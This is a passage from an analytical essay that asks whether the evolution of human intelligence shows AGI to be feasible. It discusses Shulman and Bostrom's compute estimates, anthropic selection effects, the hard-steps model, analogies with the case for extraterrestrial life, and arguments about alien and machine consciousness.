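"Not hard" here means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, so most planets with life eventually develop human-level intelligence.

The second version keeps the first two premises but proposes a specific method, rerunning evolution on a computer. It would use a genetic algorithm, a program that makes random changes to a population of candidate solutions, tests them, and builds the next generation from the best. If computers will soon be fast enough to do as much of this searching as nature did, people should get similar results without understanding intelligence. Anyone can also try to estimate how much computation the method would need.

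### What would it cost to run evolution again?

Shulman and Bostrom's estimate of the computation needed to repeat the evolution of intelligence leaves out most of the history of life. A computer runs on electricity, so its builders don't have to reinvent the chemistry by which cells get their energy. They may only need to repeat the evolution of nervous systems, which took less than a billion years. Natural selection tested each design in a living animal, so the estimate counts the neurons that a computer would have to simulate to run the same tests.

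Most of these neurons belong to insects. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, together they have 10²⁴. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. People hardly affect the total, because before farming all human brains contained fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in total.

To fit a billion years into one year, the computer must simulate a billion seconds of life every second. That means 10²⁵ × 10⁹, or 10³⁴, seconds of neuron activity per second. The remaining factor is the number of operations needed to simulate one neuron for one second, which depends on the level of detail.

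| Model of a neuron | Operations per neuron per simulated second | Operations per second for the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper figure follows from their assumptions, but the lower one seems to be a mistake, since it would allow each neuron only one operation every thousand seconds. The model that needs the least computation gives 10³⁴.

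In 2012 the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, performed about 10¹⁶ operations a second. The fastest now exceed 10¹⁸. Clusters built for AI do more by using less precise arithmetic. A million chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second each would reach 10²¹, which is still ten trillion times too slow for the row of the table that requires the least computation. Shulman and Bostrom cite a tenfold improvement in ordinary computers every 6.7 years. At that rate, the gap would take about 87 years to close.

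They expected engineers to be much more efficient than nature, though. Natural selection doesn't favour intelligence as such. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal that will probably die young gains little from being able to learn. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could select for reasoning directly, set tests of steadily increasing difficulty, and stop each test long before the end of a simulated animal's life.

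Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much all this would reduce the computation needed. It might be by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A reduction of 5 would bring the lowest estimate down to 10²⁹, which is still out of reach. A reduction of 25 would bring it down to 10⁹, which a phone can do, and would put even the highest estimate within reach of a large AI cluster. Simulating the animals' environment could add to the computation needed. A simple artificial world might be enough, but simulating a natural environment down to its microscopic physics would be infeasible. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that this version of the argument could succeed.

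Even if the argument from simulating evolution fails, AGI could still be within reach, since nobody has to build it by genetic algorithm, and today's leading systems learn mainly by other methods. The estimated computing needed to rerun evolution can still serve as a rough upper limit on what AGI will need, as it does in some later forecasts. But it is an upper limit only if the Earth was a typical planet. If evolution reaches human-level intelligence on one in a thousand planets with life, a programmer should expect to need about a thousand runs, which adds three orders of magnitude to the computing required. If it succeeds on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, that adds a thousand orders of magnitude, and no plausible saving in computing would offset the increase.

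### Nobody lives on the planets where evolution failed

Evolution's success on Earth does not show that the odds of it producing intelligence are better than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. However rarely evolution produces intelligence, every evolved civilisation will find that it did so on their planet, because nobody exists on the other planets to notice the failure. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

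People were bound to find that evolution had produced their intelligence, whether that was easy or hard, so under Bayes' rule the finding can't show which it was. Both versions of the argument infer directly from this finding that intelligence was not hard to evolve, so that inference is unsupported.

Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were very hard to evolve, people would probably find themselves on a planet without bats or dolphins. The existence of these animals is therefore good evidence that sonar is fairly easy to evolve. Human existence isn't the same kind of evidence about intelligence.

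Some biologists have thought that intelligent life is extremely unlikely to evolve. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) reports an estimate by Ayala that an Earthlike planet with single-celled life has less than one chance in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of producing an intelligent species. Nobody knows enough about evolution to calculate such a number with any confidence, but as the paper points out, human existence doesn't contradict the estimate, so rejecting it requires some other reason.

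The objection needs a large enough universe. If there are too few planets for even one success to be likely, the hard hypothesis implies that there would probably be no observers, so the existence of some would normally count against it. Odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ per planet would require a universe enormously larger than the part we can see, which has far fewer than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ atoms. Cosmologists do take theories of an infinite universe seriously, and in some of them anything with a nonzero chance happens somewhere. Odds of one in a billion would not require such a theory, and they would still be a serious problem for any plan to run evolution again.

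### The coin and the numbered rooms

Shulman and Bostrom use an example to explain two competing rules for what people may infer from their own existence. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows the set-up, but nobody can see into the other rooms. Ann, one of these people, learns that her room is among the first ten. How should she think the coin landed?

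The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is that observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their reference class, the group with which they compare themselves. Here the reference class is everyone God created. Before Ann sees her number, heads and tails are equally likely. She was certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had a 1 percent chance of being in one if it landed tails. Bayes' rule then gives heads a probability of 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.005), or about 99 percent.

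The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that, other things being equal, a person's existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails produces a hundred times as many people as heads, so before Ann sees her number she should consider tails a hundred times as likely. Her number then favours heads by a factor of a hundred. The two factors cancel, so she ends at 50 percent, and exactly ten people are in her position whichever way the coin lands.

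Suppose someone thinks intelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to evolve, where "hard" means that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the odds stay equal because in both cases all such beings live where intelligence evolved, so the objection holds. Under SIA, the objection fails because the easy hypothesis implies that many more people like us exist, which makes it about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one.

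The self-indication assumption (SIA) dismisses the possibility that intelligence is hard to evolve too easily. Suppose the hard hypothesis puts the odds of intelligence evolving at one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and biologists found evidence that made it a trillion trillion times as likely as the easy one. Someone using SIA would still favour the easy hypothesis by a factor of 10⁹⁷⁶, and Shulman and Bostrom remark that such a person should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent. SIA also turns any nonzero prior probability that there are infinitely many observers like us into certainty. Philosophers call this overconfidence the "presumptuous philosopher" problem. Humans appeared late in the Earth's history and see no sign of aliens. Both observations would be unusual if intelligence arose quickly everywhere, so SIA allows for some difficulty, but not for odds like one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

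SSA has the opposite problem, because its answers can depend on who belongs to the reference class. If Ann compares herself only with people in the first ten rooms, she learns nothing from her number and stays at 50 percent. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a rule that they think avoids both problems. It multiplies the probability that someone with exactly Ann's memories exists by the probability of picking her at random from all observers. In the coin toss, the first factor is the same for heads and tails, since ten people have a chance of being Ann in either case. The second is 1/10 for heads and 1/1,000 for tails, so heads comes out a hundred times as likely, as under SSA. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough, though they leave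 the formal theory for later work.

The dispute between these rules remains open. Someone who accepts SIA can grant the second premise with almost no biological evidence, which seems a poor way to settle a question about biology. Everyone else needs evidence that selection effects can't explain.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

If human-level intelligence requires some earlier development, every intelligent species will find that development at least once among its own ancestors. This selection effect does not guarantee that the development happened twice, or anywhere else on the family tree. So when separate lineages evolve the same ability independently, which biologists call convergent evolution, the ability is probably not very hard to evolve from where those lineages started.

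In 1976 Moravec relied on the separate evolution of intelligence in distantly related animals. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses have large brains, good memories and some use of tools. Moravec describes a filmed octopus that met a lobster in a corked fishbowl. After going back and forth between the bowl and its lair, it wrapped three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulled. Crows and people last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants and people last shared an ancestor about 100 million years ago. Moravec tells of elephants that stuffed the bells they wore with mud before sneaking into a plantation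 at night to steal bananas.

Stories like these can make an animal seem more intelligent than it is. Scientific American reports that octopuses learn to unscrew jars, even from the inside, but that they learn slowly and that experiments on them have given mixed results. Still, several lineages evolved memory, learning and simple tool use separately, so it would be hard to argue that these abilities required luck of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

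Shulman and Bostrom list several ways the evolution of intelligence could still have depended on luck. One is that the luck was in something the lineages share. Neurons evolved before people and octopuses separated, so convergence can't show that neurons were easy to evolve. The common ancestor may also have had some inconspicuous advantage. Eyes evolved many times, for example, but all of them use opsins, proteins that the common ancestor of animals with eyes already had. The lineages also share a planet and its history. Crows, elephants and people all come from groups that flourished after an asteroid killed most of the dinosaurs, and if large brains depended on that accident, these three cases are less independent than they look.

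Evolution could also have needed luck at a later stage. A chess program can beat any human at chess without being close to general intelligence, and it may likewise be impossible to turn an octopus brain into something like a human brain through a series of small improvements. Comparing birds with primates might provide some evidence. AI Impacts suggests that if primates do especially well for their number of neurons or the energy their brains use, the primate design could be special, and evolution could have been limited more by design than by brain size. That would make the task harder for engineers, because they can buy more hardware but have to find the design themselves.

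No other living species has reached human-level intelligence. This is weaker evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve than it seems, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from following. Humans have occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and have caused many extinctions. The Neanderthals may be an example, though researchers still debate whether modern humans caused their extinction.

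Convergent evolution therefore makes the evolution of clever animals from primitive nervous systems look fairly easy. It doesn't show how hard it was for neurons to evolve, or for clever animals to evolve into humans.

### Counting the hard steps

The dates of evolutionary events provide some evidence about those gaps. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to appear on Earth was close to the Sun's total lifetime, within a factor of two or so. He saw no reason why the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence should match the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, people should have appeared earlier in Earth's history. He concluded that it is probably much longer, so most planets run out of time, and intelligence tends to appear late on the few where it appears at all.

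Carter suggested that human evolution included a few hard steps, which are developments that intelligence requires but that would typically take longer than the planet stays habitable. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) found in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that the most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*.

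The economist Robin Hanson explained the model with locks, in an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly everyone fails, and only successes get reported. In those successes, the two easy locks take about their usual time, but the three hard ones all take roughly the same time, perhaps a quarter of an hour, because an attempt that took much longer on them would have failed. If the hardest lock took a million years on average instead, the reported times would hardly change.

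The time left over at the end of the hour is also about as long as the time between two hard locks, which makes it possible to estimate how many hard steps there were. If each of *n* steps has a small, constant chance of happening in any given year, the probability of completing all of them within time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among planets that succeed before their habitable lifetime *T* runs out, the share that had already succeeded by time *t* is therefore

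(*t* ÷ *T*)ⁿ

People appeared after about 4.5 billion years. If the Earth stays habitable for another 1.1 billion, *t* ÷ *T* is about 0.8. With one hard step, 80 percent of successful planets would have succeeded at least this early. With seven steps, the share falls to about 22 percent, close to Hanson's figure of 21. With twenty it is about 1 percent, and with a hundred it is less than one in a billion. The timing is therefore compatible with a handful of hard steps but rules out hundreds.

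The estimate depends on how much longer the Earth will be habitable. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) modelled how plants, rock weathering and climate will interact as the Sun brightens, and found that land plants might last another 1.6 to 1.86 billion years instead of one billion. With 1.86 billion years left, the share for seven steps drops to about 9 percent, which suggests fewer hard steps.

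The model limits the number of unlikely steps but not how unlikely each one was, so even an exact count would leave the main uncertainty in place. A single step that succeeds on one planet in ten would leave the same pattern of dates as one that succeeds on one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, as in the example of the million-year lock.

For AI, it also matters where the hard steps fell. Carter's first two suggestions were the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) takes up a similar pair, the genetic code and symbolic language. Only the second step in each pair might be an obstacle for engineers. Researchers disagree about how readily life begins. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) argues from early fossils that it begins quickly on planets like the Earth, while Brewer and colleagues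 find that its early start here does not rule out life being rare. But nobody has to create a living cell to write a program, so if the only unlikely steps were the origin of life or of complex cells, intelligence could be extremely rare in the universe and still not especially difficult to design.

In the hard-steps model, a few hard steps spread over billions of years are unlikely to cluster at the end, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that there was probably at most one in the 6 million years since people and chimpanzees shared an ancestor. But even one may be enough to make the evolution of human intelligence unlikely. Shulman's slides leave three main possibilities open. Human-level intelligence may evolve easily once there are simple nervous systems. There may be one hard step between clever animals and people. Or the first neurons may, by luck, have had a design that was easy to extend,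 in which case the clever animals that evolved later all benefited from the same luck.

### Did people have to wait for oxygen?

Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. Carter had said it was hard to think of a reason why people should have arrived much later than evolution required, but Earth scientists have suggested several. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need an atmosphere with at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen. The air has reliably contained that much for only roughly the last 400 million years, about 9 percent of the Earth's history. Complex cells and animals also couldn't evolve until there was enough oxygen, though they needed far less. Each step may have happened fairly soon after the environment allowed it.

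If people could have existed from 400 million years ago until 1.1 billion years from now, they appeared little more than a quarter of the way through that period. Carter's near-coincidence then mostly disappears, and so does his reason for thinking that evolution usually needs much longer. *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?* had already objected in the 1990s that the match between the two timescales need not make civilisations rare.

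Mills and colleagues also have to explain why each of the five candidates seems to have happened only once. Other instances may have died out and left no trace. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* turned captured bacteria into structures that carry out photosynthesis about 100 million years ago, separately from the similar event that gave plants theirs. Scientists had long thought that complex cells had done this only once. Only three such species of amoeba are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about them. Or the first success may have prevented a second by filling the available niche or changing the environment. Life probably began when the air had no oxygen, so it may have prevented a second origin of life by filling the air with oxygen.

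The paper shows that the same history fits a model without hard steps, though it does not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Since the history fits both models, there is reason to trust neither Carter's pessimism nor the opposite inference that intelligence evolved easily. The rise of oxygen might also have been improbable in its own right. That would not count against building AI, just as an improbable origin of life would not, because engineers already have an atmosphere with oxygen.

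### From evolution to engineers

Even if human-level intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, the argument still requires its third premise, that what is not hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. Selection effects are irrelevant to this premise, because it compares two ways of searching and doesn't depend on how often either succeeds across the universe.

Shulman defends the argument from evolution by claiming that a problem evolution could solve should usually be easier for people. People have theories and can plan ahead, while evolution can only explore small changes near what already exists. People have also mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, none of which evolution produced. But Shulman notes that evolution had far more time and far larger populations, and that the advantage of intelligent search may vary from problem to problem.

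The upper bound is also extremely high, because something can be "not hard" for evolution and still take a billion years of trials, with 10²⁵ neurons running at once. To match that within a few decades, engineers would need methods that are better by an enormous factor. This is the same unknown factor that might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude in the other version of the argument. The first version doesn't include an estimate of it but depends on it just as much. Shulman and Bostrom accept that confidence in engineers needs support from outside the evolutionary argument. They add that someone with enough of that confidence wouldn't need the evolutionary argument, since they would expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

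Vision is a useful test because it was clearly not hard to evolve. Mills and colleagues cite an estimate that image-forming eyes evolved about 40 times. Yet in 1976 Moravec listed seeing, hearing and common sense among the tasks on which computers had been most disappointing. Engineers eventually built machines that recognise objects and describe photographs, so the premise held in this case. But this took decades longer than the ten years in which Moravec had hoped to close the gap in computing power, and he could not have used the evolution of eyes to predict how long it would take.

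## Is the case for general AI like the case for extraterrestrial life?

The argument from evolution, like the case for extraterrestrial life, relies on the history of one planet. Philosophers have looked closely at how well that history supports the case for extraterrestrial life. We know of one inhabited planet and one species with general intelligence. If one example is too few to justify confidence that life exists elsewhere, it may also be too few to justify confidence that AGI is possible.

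### Big numbers and a typical planet

The usual reason for expecting life elsewhere is that it could exist in so many places. The astronaut Helen Sharman, for instance, has said that with so many billions of stars there must be all sorts of life. Cowie (2025), in *Optimism in the Search for Extraterrestrial Life?*, calls this the big numbers argument. He considers a fairly strong conclusion, that life is common enough for a search to have a reasonable chance of finding it. If only one or two other planets in the galaxy had life, astronomers would have little hope of finding them among billions.

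The expected number of inhabited planets is the number of suitable planets multiplied by the probability that life starts on each. With a hundred billion suitable planets, a probability of one in a million gives 100,000 inhabited ones. A probability of one in 10²⁰ gives a billionth of one, so almost certainly none. Astronomers can estimate the number of planets, but nobody knows the probability. However many suitable planets there are, it could be so small that life probably starts on none of them. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki, 2016) allows for probabilities of intelligent life as low as one in 10 to the power 10¹²².

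Many people who search for alien civilisations assume that the Earth is a fairly typical planet, an assumption known as the mediocrity principle or Copernican principle. Di Lauro (2024) writes in *Theoretical and empirical issues of the Mediocrity Principle* that Sebastian von Hoerner applied it to alien civilisations in 1961, when he assumed that our planetary system and civilisation were about average. Di Lauro points out that this reasoning has the same form as an argument Thomas Reid made in 1785. The reasoning infers from the Earth alone that any planet with certain of the Earth's features has life, and concludes that many planets have life because many have those features.

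A single case can still be evidence. Someone who draws a marble at random from a bag and gets a red one has some reason to think that red is the most common colour. Brewer and colleagues quantify this kind of inference by imagining a woman who has spent her whole life in a jail cell. She knows that she was born in Wales, but not how many people live there or in the United States. If she starts by treating every split between the two populations as equally likely, her birthplace raises the probability that Wales has the larger population from 50 to 75 percent. Correct reasoning from a single draw can easily lead to a wrong conclusion, as it does here, since the United States has more people.

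### Shoelaces and spaghetti bolognese

The philosopher Roy Mash (1993), in *Big Numbers and Induction in the Case for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, observed that arguments for alien intelligence nearly always appeal openly to big numbers and often covertly generalise from a single instance. He thought the dispute came down to conflicting intuitions, and that nobody could settle it with the knowledge of the time. Cowie believes Mash's scepticism is still reasonable, and explains two faults in the argument that relies on Earth being typical.

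One fault of the argument is that it proves too much. If the presence of something on Earth were a reason to expect it on many other planets, we should expect shoelaces there as well as life. Anyone who wants to infer life but not shoelaces has to explain in which respects the Earth is typical. According to Di Lauro, Mash also pressed this question. Is the Earth typical in its distance from its star, its liquid water, its large moon, or its inhabitants who wonder about aliens?

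The other fault is that the Earth is not a random sample, because of the observation selection effect that also affects the argument from evolution. Cowie compares this to drawing from a bag in which any marble turns red when touched. Drawing a red marble then shows nothing about the colour of the rest.

Di Lauro adds André Kukla's objection that the mediocrity principle relies on treating "there is life elsewhere" and "there isn't" as equally likely when nobody has any evidence. This rule gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. If there are only two other planets, the rule gives a 50 percent chance of life elsewhere when applied to the pair, but a 75 percent chance when applied to each planet separately. Applied separately to a thousand planets, it makes life elsewhere practically certain.

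Since Mash wrote, astronomers have found planets around other stars, many at distances where water could stay liquid, and oceans under the ice of some moons in our solar system. Carbon, nitrogen and the other main elements of living things are plentiful beyond the Earth, as are some simple molecules made from them. Cowie accepts all this but argues that it still isn't enough. Water and those elements are also necessary for spaghetti bolognese, which nobody expects to find on other planets. A list of necessary conditions supports confidence only when it is nearly complete. Someone who finds all the hearts, clubs and spades in a bag needs only the diamonds to have a full pack, but nobody has a comparable list for life.

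Even the simplest living thing is so complex that estimates of its chance of forming by random combination are as low as one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A person with a hundred billion tickets in a lottery with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers has one chance in 10⁹⁸⁹ of winning. Life presumably didn't form by random combination, but to be optimistic one has to know that the real process had much better odds. Cowie describes two ways to find out:

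- Scientists could examine a representative sample of suitable places and count how many have life.
- They could discover the mechanism by which life began, and calculate how often it should succeed.

Neither is available yet. Cowie allows that optimism could also be reasonable if several competing theories of life's origin all made life fairly likely, even if nobody knew which theory was true. As he reads the research, these theories tend to make life unlikely because they require finely tuned conditions. RNA, the molecule on which one popular theory relies, also breaks down easily in water.

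### Does life's early start help?

Life appeared early in the Earth's history, and some scientists take this as a sign that it starts easily. Cowie compares this reasoning to the case of a weekly lottery with an unknown number of entrants. Someone who wins in the first week should lean towards thinking that few people entered.

Cowie considers three objections. The first is that the argument seems to make everything on the early Earth common, including an ocean of exactly 186.21 quintillion gallons. He replies that only the exact figure makes this absurd, since oceans in general may well be common. The second is that life seems to have started only once in some four billion years, which suggests that its start was a rare piece of luck. He replies that existing life may have prevented a second start, as Mills and colleagues also suggest. The third is that observers may appear only where life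 began early enough for them to evolve. Our own early start would then be poor evidence that life starts easily, just as a survey of a street where only lottery winners can afford to live would be poor evidence that the lottery is easy to win. He replies that most stars last far longer than the Sun and so allow more time, and that evolution may have been unusually slow on Earth.

His main criticism is that the early start changes the probability too little. Spiegel and Turner (2011) calculated the size of the change in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*. If life starts easily, it almost certainly starts early. If life is extremely unlikely to start, and people could exist only if it began within a certain window, then given that people exist, it was equally likely to have begun at any moment in that window. An early start therefore favours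 the first hypothesis by a factor of about the length of the window divided by the time life took to start. With a window of 3 billion years and a start after 200 million, the factor is 15. But if evolution needs about 3 billion years to produce people, the window shrinks to 900 million years. With that window and an estimate that puts the start later, after 800 million years, the factor is only 1.1.

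Newer dating of early life supports the optimists. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* uses an estimate that the last common ancestor of all known life lived 4.2 billion years ago, some 200 million years after the oceans formed. Someone who began with even odds that life starts quickly under Earth-like conditions should now put them at 13 to 1 or higher, which is about 93 percent confidence. The oldest fossils alone had given less than 4 to 1. But someone who thought a quick start a million times less likely than a slow one should still think it about 77,000 times less likely. Cowie's verdict that the prior dominates is therefore right for a prior that extreme, but too strong for someone who began with even odds.

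Even if life starts quickly on planets like the Earth, it could still be uncommon, because such planets might be very rare. We don't know how closely a planet would have to resemble the Earth for life to start there, because we don't know how life began here. Spiegel and Turner point out that finding a single independent origin of life, in our solar system or beyond it, would be much stronger evidence that life is common than its early start on Earth.

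Cowie also discusses an argument that doesn't depend on dates. If someone threw a pack of cards in the air and they landed spelling his name, he wouldn't believe it was a fluke. The origin of life looks far less likely than that, so perhaps some process made it probable. Cowie is unsure that a fluke can be ruled out here, and he points out that a process can be more than a fluke and still succeed very rarely.

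### Can humanity count as a data point?

Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, think the sceptics concede too much to selection effects. They follow Daniel Whitmire, who compares life on Earth to a coin that has already landed heads ten times. The result is now certain whatever the coin is like, but people still compare how likely different coins were to produce it beforehand. A fair coin had a 1 in 1,024 chance, while a two-headed coin was certain to do it. Whitmire thinks people should treat the origin of life the same way.

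If theory predicts an average of *n* civilisations in the observable universe, the probability of at least one is

1 − e⁻ⁿ

This falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 0.051, so Baak and Snoek reject any lower value of *n* with 95 percent confidence. Given that humanity exists, they put the chance of at least one other civilisation at 42 percent if *n* is 1 and about 2.5 percent if *n* is 0.051.

The coin differs from the Earth because someone would have been there to see it land tails. The limit also depends on the choice of region. The observable universe is centred on us, so it contains at least one civilisation however rare civilisations are. In a much larger universe, an average region of that size could hold far fewer than 0.051 civilisations, and any civilisation that did exist would still be at the centre of a region containing at least one. Brewer and colleagues derive nearly the same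 formula for the universe as a whole, and conclude that human existence rules out only those theories on which observers would be unlikely to exist anywhere. Our existence is therefore good evidence that intelligent life is possible, but very little evidence about whether it is common.

### From planets to designs

Cowie's paper is about biology and doesn't discuss AI, so applying his criticism to AGI means deciding what corresponds to what. The natural choices are these:

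| Part of the argument | Extraterrestrial life | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Known example | The Earth | Human beings |
| Big number | Planets and moons | Possible designs |
| Known ingredients | Water and the elements of life | Neurons, data and computing power |
| Missing knowledge | How chemicals became living things | How to turn the ingredients into general intelligence |

Human beings are a single example, as the Earth is, but the question is different. Astronomers want to know whether life is common, while the first question about AGI is whether it is possible, which one example is enough to show. Cowie's first objection doesn't apply here, since shoelaces are certainly possible too. It also doesn't matter that the example wasn't chosen at random. Someone who searches a bag until she finds a red marble learns that the bag contained one, even though she learns nothing about the proportion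 of red ones.

Getting from a living brain to a machine still takes a further argument, such as the one from physics, and Mash's question about which features matter comes up again. Some reasoning about AGI does make the mistake that Cowie describes. For example, someone might argue that because the human brain is a very large network and is intelligent, any large enough network will be intelligent. But an elephant's brain weighs more than three times as much as a human's, which suggests that size is not enough.

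The analogy between planets and designs is weaker. There are far more possible programs than planets. There are about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ possible programs of a million bits, which is small by today's standards. If one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of these were an AGI, there would be about 10³⁰⁰⁰³⁰ such programs, yet someone who had tested a billion random ones every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly have found none. Each suitable planet is a separate chance for life to begin, so more planets make it more likely that life exists somewhere. But a design does nothing until somebody builds it, so more possible designs may only give engineers more to search through.

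We therefore can't conclude from the large number of possible designs that people will find one that works. We can't even conclude that a working design exists without estimating how many designs would work, and nobody has a reliable estimate. Engineers don't choose designs at random, though, and they need only one that works, whereas Cowie's optimist needs many inhabited planets.

The spaghetti bolognese objection applies to AGI almost unchanged. Chips and a large collection of text don't amount to a mind, just as water and carbon don't amount to a meal. People who say that AGI requires only more data and computing power are in effect claiming that we already have every other ingredient. They may be right, but to know that, they would need a nearly complete list of what general intelligence requires. In one respect the ingredients of AGI are even less certain than those of life, because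 a machine might not need anything like neurons.

The mechanism is the more promising of Cowie's two routes to justified optimism about AGI. Nobody knows how the first living things formed, but biologists know in outline two processes that produce general intelligence: natural selection, which produced it once over billions of years, and the growth and learning of children, which produce it millions of times a year. This knowledge is too vague to calculate the odds of success, but it gives engineers somewhere to start. They can examine brains, copy what seems important, test the result and change it. The artificial neural networks in today's leading AI systems began as simplified models of nerve cells.

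Engineers can affect whether AGI ever exists by learning about intelligence, whereas nothing biologists learn about life on Earth changes the number of inhabited planets. So even if a random design would probably fail, a directed search might succeed. It's still uncertain how much having an example to study helps, since biologists have studied living cells for centuries and still don't know how chemicals first produced one.

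### Pedro on priors

The two-page preprint *Non-informative priors vs. Fermi Paradox and Artificial General Intelligence* (Pedro, 2023) compares aliens and AGI directly. Pedro starts from the point that every use of Bayes' rule requires a prior and that no prior is best in all cases, and he applies this to intelligence as well. He sees no reason to call a human-like AI more advanced than AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player, because the human-like AI would probably lose to it at Go. He regards both "life" and "intelligence" as human-centred ideas that become inconsistent when people apply them to very different things.

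Pedro then turns to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has seen signs of aliens although there seem to be many Earth-like planets. He argues that on any planet, many kinds of self-sustaining processes compete for energy and other resources, and being alive or intelligent gives a process no obvious advantage. He concludes that it is very uncertain how often this competition leads to civilisations that send out signals, so there is no paradox. He thinks the path to human-like AI is just as uncertain, and suggests that competition might cut it short if, for example, a small group with superior war robots banned further AI research.

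Pedro's examples concern whether people will reach AGI, but they give no reason to think it is impossible or that people couldn't build it if they kept trying. His comparison also leaves out the difference between blind competition and deliberate search. The remark about AlphaGo is also weak, since a generally intelligent machine could write a Go program or simply use one.

### Conscious aliens and machines that mimic

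Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) also appeal to mediocrity, in an argument about consciousness, in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They call a species behaviourally sophisticated if it can pursue complex goals, communicate in complex ways and cooperate. They assume that at least a thousand such species arise in the observable universe, or about one for every billion galaxies. They argue that humans would be inexplicably lucky to be the only conscious ones, or nearly so. They conclude that people should assume a behaviourally sophisticated alien is conscious unless they find a specific reason to doubt it.

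Schwitzgebel and Pober reply to the shoelace objection by arguing that only striking coincidences need an explanation. Any particular hand of five cards is improbable, but a royal flush is also striking. They think it would be similarly striking if humans were the only conscious species, but not if they were the only species with shoelaces. They also restrict the comparison to groups in which we don't already know whether humans are special. This rules out the group of all things that contain carbon, for example, because it includes lumps of coal and humans are obviously special among its members.

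Two weaknesses remain. First, the thousand species are an assumption based on astrobiologists' estimates rather than on any sample of planets. In Nautilus' *Aliens Probably Have Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel calls the view that humanity is alone in the observable universe respectable but uncommon. Second, only conscious beings can notice that they are conscious, and they would notice this however rare consciousness was. Schwitzgebel and Pober respond by counting every behaviourally sophisticated being as an observer, conscious or not. The surprise therefore depends on the choice of reference class, as it does under the self-sampling assumption.

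Schwitzgebel and Pober are less willing to attribute consciousness to AI. In the textbook example of mimicry, the viceroy butterfly looks like the toxic monarch because predators avoid monarchs, so its wings are poor evidence that it is toxic. Likewise, a toy that says "hello" doesn't intend to greet anyone. Large language models first learn to match human writing, for readers who will understand it as writing. Their fluent text is therefore weak evidence of consciousness, even though the same text from a person would normally indicate it. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that later training, which rewards correct answers and successful actions, makes the models less purely mimics, and that a mimic might happen to be conscious. Their argument removes one reason for attributing consciousness to these models but doesn't show that they lack it.

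A companion paper, Pober and Schwitzgebel's *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, is about what conscious beings can be made of. A thousand species that evolved separately would probably not all share human biochemistry. Some might use silicon atoms alongside carbon in sulphuric acid, for instance. Since it would be odd if only the species made like us were conscious, some conscious species are probably made of other materials. Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about whether computer chips could be among those materials. Pober would assume that today's chips can't support consciousness until someone gives a reason to think they can. Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to exclude them in advance if they can support sophisticated enough behaviour.

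That condition matters most for AGI. Schwitzgebel and Pober start with sophisticated behaviour and ask whether it involves any experience, whereas the question about AGI is whether a machine can behave that way. A mimic could therefore be an AGI whether or not it felt anything. Schwitzgebel and Pober don't insist that present AI falls short of roughly human-level behavioural sophistication.

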